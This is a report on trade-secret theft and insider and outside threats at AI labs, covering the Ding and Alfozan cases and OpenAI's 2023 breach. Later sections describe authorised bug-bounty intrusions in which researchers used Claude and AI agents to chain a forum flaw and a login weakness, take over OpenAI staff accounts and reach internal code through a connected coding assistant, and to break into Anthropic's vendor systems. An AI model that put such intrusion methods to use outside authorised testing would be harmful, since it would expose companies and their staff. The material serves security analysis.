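To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that someone took a secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine for each count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and $5 million, and requires proof that the person intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, known in American law as an instrumentality. A private company is not an instrumentality merely because it is Chinese.

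Trade secret theft and economic espionage both depend on what the person intended, so prosecutors needn't prove that a competitor or government ever received the secret. The lack of any transfer therefore didn't clear Ding of theft, and the espionage counts depended on what he intended and when.

The government had evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state. In late 2023, he applied to a government-sponsored recruitment programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. The Justice Department said he also intended to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop chips. But all of this evidence dates from September 2023 or later, and he had uploaded the trade secrets earlier, between May 2022 and April 2023.

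To fill the gap, prosecutors first argued that a jury could infer from Ding's plans in the autumn that he had held the same intention earlier. Chhabria called that "too great a leap". They also argued that Ding committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the files from his personal account to his own computer. The judge doubted that moving files he had already stolen could count as stealing them again. At a hearing in June, he also told prosecutors that they hadn't presented the December download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

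On 20 August, the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it.

After the verdict, an FBI official said that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government" and that this was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Neither description fits now that the espionage convictions have been overturned. The government can appeal the acquittal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but in August it hadn't said whether it would.

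Under the judge's reasoning, an engineer who copies documents before looking for a state customer may be guilty only of theft, unless prosecutors can show that he had the state in mind when he copied them.

### The sentence and deterrence

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

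Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). The defence wanted three months of home confinement, arguing that the federal sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months because Google had lost nothing and prosecutors couldn't show that Ding meant to cause it a financial loss. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), the defence also relied on Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company going.

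Chhabria thought that range was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He said that the seriousness of the offence and the need to deter Ding and others made a sentence without prison "hard to swallow". He went above the range but stayed far below what the government wanted. If sentences depend heavily on proven losses, a thief caught before he can use the material may get a short sentence, however valuable the material is.

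Other sentences have varied widely. UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) reported two years for Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer convicted of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and 20 years for Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer. Chenguang Gong received 46 months for a single count of theft involving missile-detection technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Gong's sentence for theft was longer than Zheng's for conspiring to commit espionage, so the type of conviction doesn't reliably predict the length of the sentence. An engineer could learn little from these cases about the likely punishment, except that prison was a real possibility.

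Someone considering a similar theft would also weigh the chances of being caught. Ding copied documents for almost a year without Google stopping him, and a more discreet employee might have escaped notice. Better monitoring might make detection more likely, but doubling the prison sentence would not.

A conviction also has consequences beyond prison. Ding's lawyers told the court that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he might have to leave the United States. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. These consequences should worry an engineer who hopes to keep working in Silicon Valley, but they matter less to one who already plans to move abroad for good, and probably very little to a foreign intelligence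 service deciding whether to recruit him.

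## The recording device at OpenAI and attempts to recruit or question staff

In October 2026, American prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of secretly recording conversations. They have charged him with one offence, intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty. A judge has set his trial for 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have also told the court about his contacts with Saudi officials, but they haven't charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets.

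### The recorder in the conference room

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who studied at MIT, spent five years at Meta and joined OpenAI in July 2025. He has been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. They worked out that someone had put it there around 28 September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). They found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relayed a Financial Times report. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and Alfozan had no permission to attend meetings there.

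The room had no camera at the time, so the criminal complaint relies on indirect evidence that Alfozan planted the device. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room eight times in September, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. Between 17 August and 16 September, he also asked an AI productivity tool about the company's meeting rooms, including where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings were due in a particular room that day. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked about making and hiding recording equipment. Investigators attribute those questions to Alfozan and say the account shared several identifiers with his own, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

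After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October, the camera filmed Alfozan entering and apparently checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended elsewhere in the building, along with his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

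OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time of Alfozan "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. It said this in the week the complaint became public, well before prosecutors described the contents of his computer. The statement also doesn't cover research plans that people discussed aloud, which a microphone in that room would have picked up.

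### The files on his laptop

OpenAI recovered no recordings from the first device. The evidence that Alfozan recorded anything comes mainly from his personal laptop, where prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files. Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. He had apparently sorted the files by date, renamed them by topic and used AI to transcribe some of them. Prosecutors believe he also uploaded at least some to Dropbox. On his phone they found a photograph of a confidential document that seemed to set out the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

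Antena 3 reported that the files totaled more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. A prosecutor later put the number of recordings at 540, but prosecutors have tied only dozens of them to OpenAI.

The dates don't quite fit the story of a single hidden device. If someone installed the recorder around 28 September and staff removed it on 30 September, it can't have made recordings throughout the month from that position. Alfozan may have used a recorder in the room earlier, or recorded some of the conversations in another way. The trial will presumably have to settle this, since recording a meeting as an invited participant is different from bugging a room. Prosecutors say the evidence strongly suggests that he recorded many meetings he neither attended nor had a right to attend.

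Prosecutors wrote that many of the OpenAI recordings contained discussion of "what may be trade secrets". In court the next day, a prosecutor said more firmly that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. Having such material is not legally the same as stealing it. As in Ding's case, prosecutors would also have to prove what he intended.

### One charge and two bail rulings

The interception charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. It covers using a device to intercept speech or trying to, so prosecutors don't have to show that Alfozan captured anything valuable or gave it to anyone. It is therefore much easier to prove than economic espionage, the charge that failed against Ding.

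The 27 October indictment contains only the interception charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. His lawyers plan to ask for a later trial date.

On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse denied Alfozan bail as a flight risk. Alfozan had offered about $1 million, which his lawyers said was everything he owned. But the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, and Tse wondered whether it would reimburse him. "Is he risking anything?" the judge asked, according to Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors also pointed to Ali Alzabarah, a former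 Twitter employee who was accused of helping Saudi officials and left the country before he could be charged, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

In November, Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's trial, expressed concern about keeping Alfozan in custody unless prosecutors disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. Prosecutors then told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November, Tse ordered his release and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

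The bond was $1 million, of which Alfozan was to pay half. Three old friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. He also can't contact OpenAI employees or see company information beyond what the court allows for his defence, according to Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). On 25 November, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported his release.

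Neither bail ruling decided whether Alfozan is guilty. The government could still add charges, and prosecutors complained that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. "Recruit" apparently means offering him a job. Engineers at leading AI companies get many job offers, and a foreign government may want someone's skills without wanting him to spy.

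His alleged questions about OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia look more suspicious. According to Antena 3, prosecutors say he repeatedly used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to look for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he tried to find out more about the meeting, including what staff had written about it in internal messages. During August and September he was in contact with people from the ministry, including the minister, who took part in a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco.

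The ministry already knew what its own officials had told OpenAI, but internal messages could have revealed what OpenAI thought of the proposals and how far it would go. That would have been useful to anyone negotiating with the company or hoping to do business between California and Riyadh, and Alfozan was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm. Prosecutors haven't settled on a motive. They told the court that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

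Prosecutors haven't publicly shown that Alfozan gave a recording to anyone in the Saudi government or that the government asked for one. They wrote in their November filing that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with that government "at the same time as he was secretly recording". The overlap is a reason to investigate, but the contact and the recording could be unrelated.

Senior officials have described the case in stronger terms than the charge supports. Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor for the San Francisco area, spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint", although the complaint charges only interception. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the arrest to the race for superintelligence and to foreign threats.

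### The defence's account

Alfozan's lawyers say he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and cooperated with investigators, giving them access to his phone. They explain the family's journey by saying that Alfozan was about to start parental leave and that immigration rules barred his wife from staying beyond 12 October because her work authorisation had ended. She and the baby left on 10 October with tickets from a Saudi naval officer, who the lawyers say is her brother-in-law. Alfozan had visited Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years, and he had an interview for American citizenship scheduled for 6 November, which suggests he didn't mean to leave for good.

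Prosecutors had also mentioned electronic devices in his home. His lawyers answered that the devices monitored the heating, the water use and the cat's litter box.

His lawyers have explained the recorder by portraying him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, Antena 3 reported. Curiosity might explain why an engineer would build a gadget and try it out at work, but it doesn't so easily explain why he would keep dozens of recordings of other people's meetings, sorted and labelled, if prosecutors have described the files correctly. In their public statements so far, his lawyers have answered the suspicion that he was fleeing better than they have explained the recordings.

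### What a microphone can pick up

A microphone is useless for copying model weights, which have to be transferred as a file. Reading the weights of a trillion-parameter model aloud at one number per second would take more than 31,000 years.

Training details are different because people have to talk about them. At 150 words a minute, an hour of conversation is 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes of text, so roughly 9 megabytes would hold more than 160 hours of continuous talk. The most valuable insight in all that talk might be a single sentence, like the Chinchilla rule.

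A recorder in a meeting room can also get around compartmentalization. Alfozan worked in OpenAI's product team and wasn't allowed into the executives' meetings. According to the complaint, people in that room discussed proprietary research, technical progress and product plans. Senior staff would often state the conclusions of months of work, such as which approach they had dropped or which one deserved more computing power. A competitor could use these conclusions without the underlying code.

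A recording would still leave out a lot, because it doesn't capture the charts on the screen and executives rarely read out the settings an engineer would need to repeat an experiment. In their account of the recordings, prosecutors mention partnerships and capabilities, which sound more like strategy than training methods. They haven't said publicly whether any recording describes how OpenAI trains a model.

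AI has made this kind of eavesdropping less laborious. Listening to 160 hours of audio would take four working weeks, but software can transcribe it and the eavesdropper can search the text for a project's name. Alfozan allegedly already had transcripts of some recordings.

### What companies warn their staff about

A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in October 2026 describes how OpenAI trains employees to notice attempts to obtain secrets. In one scenario from a training session, a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work amid the small talk. This is a textbook case of elicitation, but the Journal didn't report that it had happened to anyone.

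People familiar with the sessions told the Journal that OpenAI also warns about outsiders who offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce employees. In one story, a foreign intelligence service sends a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he turns her away, it sends a red-haired woman and then a young man. OpenAI tells this story to warn staff that they could be targets too. Nobody in the report claims that a spy has seduced an OpenAI employee. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

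OpenAI asks employees not to wear its logo outside the office, which makes them harder to pick out in places such as a playground. It also asks them to use screen filters on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case someone has compromised the cleaning or kitchen staff. These precautions would not have kept out Alfozan, who was an employee with a badge.

The best-documented recruitment of a technology worker by a foreign official took place at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East. In 2022 a jury convicted him of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he received 42 months in prison. According to the earlier indictment, as reported in Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics*, a Saudi official met him during a visit to Twitter's offices in May 2014 and kept in touch by email and phone. That December,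 the official allegedly gave him a watch worth at least $20,000, after which Abouammo allegedly looked up the contact details of two critics of the kingdom. Two months later, the official allegedly put $100,000 into a relative's bank account in Lebanon.

The official wanted information about dissidents, but he could have used the same approach on someone who knew how a company trained its models. He was patient and generous, and he began with an ordinary business meeting. Twitter required employees to report gifts, but Abouammo allegedly didn't report the watch.

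It is hard to know how often anyone approaches AI researchers in this way, because a target of skilled elicitation may never realise what happened, and a company that discovers an attempt has little reason to announce it. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that the approaches are rare, and no evidence that they are common. Randy Watt, a security consultant, told the Journal that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but the Journal gave no data for this figure, and his firm sells threat assessments to companies.

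### The claim that Chinese spies already work at the laboratories

Jacob Coxon was a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026 with public warnings about the dangers of AI. In an October podcast, he said that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies. He told the host he was "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

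He argues that the AI companies recruit quickly from around the world and vet people lightly, while defence contractors check backgrounds strictly and restrict the hiring of foreigners. He has worked at both companies, so he should have some idea of how they vet staff. But weak vetting shows only that a spy could get in, and NDTV's account contains no name, incident or document showing that one did.

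Coxon may still be right, because one spy is enough to make the claim true. If a company has 5,000 employees and each independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting to Chinese intelligence, the chance of at least one spy is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^5,000, or about 92 percent. If the individual chance is 1 in 20,000, the result drops to about 22 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody outside an intelligence service is likely to know the real one. Reasonable-looking assumptions can produce a figure of 90 percent, but the answer depends almost entirely on those assumptions.

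Officials in the Trump administration have also called the employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness, and some allege that such employees share secrets with Beijing. The Journal reported this without giving an example from an AI laboratory. It did state that Ding gave Google's material to China, but the trial didn't show that he had given it to anyone.

American AI laboratories have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, and NDTV links these accusations to infiltration. But a customer can distill a model from outside the laboratory, so distillation isn't evidence that staff are helping.

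Coxon also warns that such insiders would let Beijing steal models at any time, which is a much stronger claim than saying that spies are present. A spy in the sales department may have no access to the weights, and even a researcher may be able to use a model without being able to copy it. How much a spy could take depends on the access each company gives its staff, which Coxon's percentage doesn't measure.

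### Suspicion by nationality

Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring rules like those in the aerospace industry, which restrict the hiring of foreigners. The argument for considering nationality is that a government has more ways to influence someone who has relatives in its country or hopes to work there again. Alfozan had talked on a podcast about eventually returning to Saudi Arabia, and the offers that prosecutors describe would have appealed to that wish.

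The objection is that such suspicion falls almost entirely on innocent people. In the example above, the company would have two or three spies on average. Even if all of them belonged to a group of 1,000 Chinese employees, more than 99 percent of the group would have done nothing wrong. A manager who kept all 1,000 away from important work would harm their careers and lose the benefit of their research in order to stop a few people he still couldn't identify.

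It would also make hiring harder. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreigners. Researchers who expect to be treated as suspects can take jobs elsewhere, including in China, and they would take what they know with them. Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, urged people not to make assumptions about his client because he is Saudi. That applies even more to the many foreign employees whom nobody has accused of anything.

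Nationality is a poor filter as well. Abouammo was a citizen of the United States and Lebanon, so a rule against Saudi employees would have stopped Alzabarah but not him. Background checks can miss a threat that develops after hiring. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Journal that employers verify who someone is and then trust what they do. Abouammo had been at Twitter for about six months when he met the Saudi official, and Alfozan had been at OpenAI for more than a year before the first question that investigators found suspicious. Routine searches of meeting rooms apply to employees of every nationality, and OpenAI reportedly found the recorder during one.

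## OpenAI's 2023 breach and the wide access inside AI companies

The discovery of the recorder didn't surprise some former OpenAI employees, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had told OpenAI's leaders and board that controls were very lax. Staff had said that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily, and by the spring of 2023 an outsider had gotten some.

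### The hacker in the message channels

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, in a story that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The story's two anonymous sources said the details came from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

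Executives told the staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's version of the story, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The company didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't see a threat to national security.

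The published accounts don't explain why OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual. A freelancer working for a government might look the same to the victim, and a real private individual can sell what he has taken. The FBI could have helped OpenAI find out which it was dealing with. Few people in 2023, though, thought the technology was dangerous enough to matter to national security. Even a year later, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society.

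Accounts differ on how much the hacker got. Reuters wrote that he took details about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI replied that he had reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging program. These accounts can both be true, because employees may well have shared valuable details about their newest model in those channels. Nobody has published the messages, which may have contained a usable training method or little more than remarks about how well a training run was going.

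### "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems from causing serious harm, gave this title to an internal memo he wrote in 2023. He presumably meant that China had little need to match OpenAI's research if it could get access to it. He later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had considered the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to keep foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets.

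He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A few weeks later, OpenAI had what he described as a major security incident, which the Times identified as the breach. He then sent the memo to members of the board, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said the department called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive", according to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*.

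OpenAI told the Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his dismissal in 2024, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. In that reply, OpenAI didn't address what human resources allegedly said.

The breach supported Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI was easy to steal from, since even someone the company took for a lone individual had managed it, but it provided no evidence that China was stealing from OpenAI. Human resources allegedly objected to singling out China, but much of the remedy, such as limiting what each employee can read, doesn't require singling out anyone. OpenAI couldn't have excluded foreigners in any case, because federal and California law forbid it to turn people away for their nationality.

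### One repository for many projects

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. According to Reuters, anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and some employees feared that a motivated person could find crucial information there.

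Companies have good reasons to work this way. If ten projects use the same piece of code, an engineer can improve it once and test all ten together. Without asking permission, a researcher can see how another team solved a problem, and might discover that the team already tried an idea and dropped it.

The disadvantage is that a thief who steals any one account can read all of this too. Suppose a company has 40 projects with 25 people on each, and each of the 1,000 accounts independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a given year. If only a project's team can read its code, the chance that a thief gets into that project during the year is 1 − 0.999^25, or about 2.5 percent. If everyone can read everything, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent, and the thief gets the other 39 projects as well.

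These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how compartmentalization limits the damage from a stolen account without making the theft less likely. Under either arrangement, the chance that a thief takes over at least one of the 1,000 accounts is 63 percent, but with compartments each stolen account exposes one project instead of forty. Compartments also limit what a dishonest employee can copy. In the open arrangement, even a member of the least important team can copy the most secret team's work.

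OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It says the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

People familiar with OpenAI's systems described the monorepo differently to the Chinese business news service 第一财经, in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026). They said it held a lot of code related to the company's algorithms, and compared it to a store of secret recipes, though without the weights. The sources agree that the weights are elsewhere. It is harder to tell how many valuable training details the monorepo contains, because a method that OpenAI doesn't consider critical could still save a competitor months of work.

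### Why volume no longer protects the code

Reuters reported that the monorepo was dense and complicated, and that this may have put off some would-be thieves. A large codebase is much harder to understand than to copy, since even 10 million lines of code would transfer in seconds (the real size of OpenAI's codebase isn't public). Someone who reads 1,000 lines an hour would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to read that much.

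An ordinary text search finds only the words the searcher types, and an outsider usually doesn't know what a team has named its new method. An AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out a task over many steps, can search by meaning. If a thief asks how a company chooses its training text, the agent can open likely files, follow the references between them and explain what it finds. It may misunderstand some of the code, but the thief can check a short list of promising files much more easily than 10 million lines of code.

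A thief may not even need to supply the agent, because employees of AI companies use assistants that can search internal code and documents, and anyone who takes over an employee's account may get the assistant too. Alfozan allegedly used an internal tool this way to look for documents about Saudi Arabia, though from inside the company.

Defenders can also trace leaks by searching internal text by meaning. OpenAI reportedly gives news articles about its internal affairs to a special version of ChatGPT that can read staff documents, Slack messages and emails. The system suggests where the information came from and who had access to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. It isn't clear whether this has caught anyone. Wide access also makes the method less useful, because finding the source document doesn't narrow the list of suspects if the whole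 company could read it.

### Hacktron at OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's monorepo in under 72 hours as part of the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they exploited a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public forum and a weakness in its login system. This let them take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026).

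One of the employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to the company's code, so the researchers could reach the repository through that employee's account. They submitted a harmless proposed change to prove they had access, and then stopped. They didn't have to break into the monorepo itself because the employee already had permission to use it, which is the weakness that employees had complained about.

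TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* says the researchers gained full access to the repository. OpenAI's review found that, apart from the proposed change, they had only read a limited amount of code and information about private repositories. TechRadar's description covers what the researchers could have opened, which is a better guide to the danger than what they did open, since a thief would have opened more.

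OpenAI confirmed both flaws. It reduced what a forum login could be used for, cancelled the affected logins and had a fix in place after about 14 hours. It thanked the researchers and paid them $6,500. The payment covered only the flaw in the login system because the forum was formally outside the bounty programme, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026).

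Hacktron said that the work on OpenAI and its forum took only a few hours of human time. The AI use cost less than $3,000, which TechRadar reported covered two months of research on several companies. An earlier Claude model had failed to produce a working attack, but a new one succeeded within about a day of its release. Hacktron concluded that complicated code no longer protects a company once a model can turn a flaw into a reliable attack. As a security firm, Hacktron has an interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI confirmed the break-in.

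The researchers were specialists and at first used a version of Claude reserved for qualified security professionals, so their success doesn't prove that an amateur could do the same. But as far as Hacktron knew, Shopify was the only company it tested that had noticed the activity, which should worry companies.

Other independent researchers told the New York Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first ignored their reports. OpenAI says it acted immediately on such reports, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

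### Cathedral at Anthropic

A few months later, a start-up called Cathedral Systems got into Anthropic's internal systems, also under a bug bounty programme. Its researchers first spent several days trying to break Anthropic's own software. They then had AI agents look for ways into the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found some in under 12 hours. Cathedral says it gained access to meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

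Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. In its confirmation, Anthropic didn't mention the Slack discussions, which are the part of Cathedral's claim most likely to involve training details. Cathedral hasn't published the messages, so outsiders can't tell how technical they were.

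The company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, the Washington Post reported. It also informed federal officials, which OpenAI had not done in 2023. But monitoring doesn't keep information secret if it flags an intruder only after he has read the messages.

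Anthropic also says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI-based security to the American government and to businesses, so a frightening report helps promote its business. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something serious and that Anthropic could have done much better.

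Infobae argues that each AI laboratory is two companies. One builds the models behind strict security, and the other pays salaries, sells licences and communicates on Slack, using the same tools as other businesses. The intruders all got in through the second company, and none of them accessed a model.

This is a useful way to think about weights, but it works less well for training details, many of which are in the company's Slack messages and shared code. Infobae also writes that the protection around the models held in both incidents, but Hacktron stopped voluntarily and Anthropic cut Cathedral off. Neither case shows whether the protection around the weights would have withstood a determined attack.

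### What tighter security would cost

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of the open research culture that the field inherited from universities, because it attracts staff and helps people develop new ideas. Limiting who can read what would prevent some of the conversations that lead to those ideas, and the company might never find out what it had missed. But Reuters' sources said that some OpenAI employees have become more worried about this openness as the technology has grown more capable.

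Staff also describe a conflict between security and speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote of AI leaders, "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure." Some employees who raised concerns got a similar impression. OpenAI disputes this and says it invests heavily in security.

Fixing a login system takes engineers away from other work, but researchers can still read each other's notes. OpenAI could therefore close the gap that Hacktron used without giving up any open discussion. Guarding against a dishonest employee does require less openness, because he doesn't need a flaw in the login system and the company can limit what he learns only by showing him less.

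### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

OpenAI began a larger security effort in August, after its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, temporarily moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work. They used Codex to investigate possible flaws, reproduce them in isolated environments and prepare fixes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they had found and fixed some serious problems. He explained in *The Defender's Window* that AI makes it easier to find old weaknesses, such as buried bugs and forgotten permissions.

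OpenAI has since described a "Defense Factory" in *The defender’s window is closing*. This automated operation continuously finds, checks and repairs weaknesses. The company has also expanded monitoring of its advanced models, including their use by its own staff, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*. Employees had often modified internal tools, such as the sandboxes where researchers test new models, without a security review. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly.

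On 2 November, after Reuters asked for comment on the employees' warnings, OpenAI announced another round of security work. This time, researchers from Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences. OpenAI also raised its bug bounties, to a maximum of $172,000 for an exceptional discovery.

The top reward has changed less than that figure suggests. It consists of a base payment of up to $100,000 plus bonuses. OpenAI had already raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, as it announced in *Security on the path to AGI*. Ordinary rewards have changed more, and on average have more than quadrupled. In one of the company's examples, a hypothetical flaw that let an attacker take over an account with one click would earn $51,577, about eight times what Hacktron received. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí*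 reported these figures and noted that the work with Cathedral was still in preparation and had no published results.

Most of these measures should make it harder for an outsider to take over an employee's account. They do much less to limit what an intruder can read once in the account, or to stop employees from misusing their own accounts. The important change for both problems is the restriction on access to sensitive work, which OpenAI has described only in general terms.

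## Engineers who change employer, and the xAI lawsuits

A company can limit what its engineers read, but engineers who leave still remember what they learned. AI companies routinely hire from one another, and some engineers have allegedly copied their old employer's files before leaving. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly copying files, and then sued OpenAI, which had offered him a job. Li's case was still open in June 2026. A judge dismissed the case against OpenAI twice, the second time permanently.

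### Files, memories and skill

An engineer who trained models at one company and then moves to another may have a copy of the training code. He may remember specific facts, such as his team's exact schedule for reducing the size of the weight adjustments. He will also have become better at his job, for instance at noticing early that a training run is going wrong.

The law deals most easily with copied files. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can sue someone who acquires its trade secrets by improper means, which include theft and breach of a duty to keep them secret. An employee who copies a file containing trade secrets may therefore be liable even if he never uses it.

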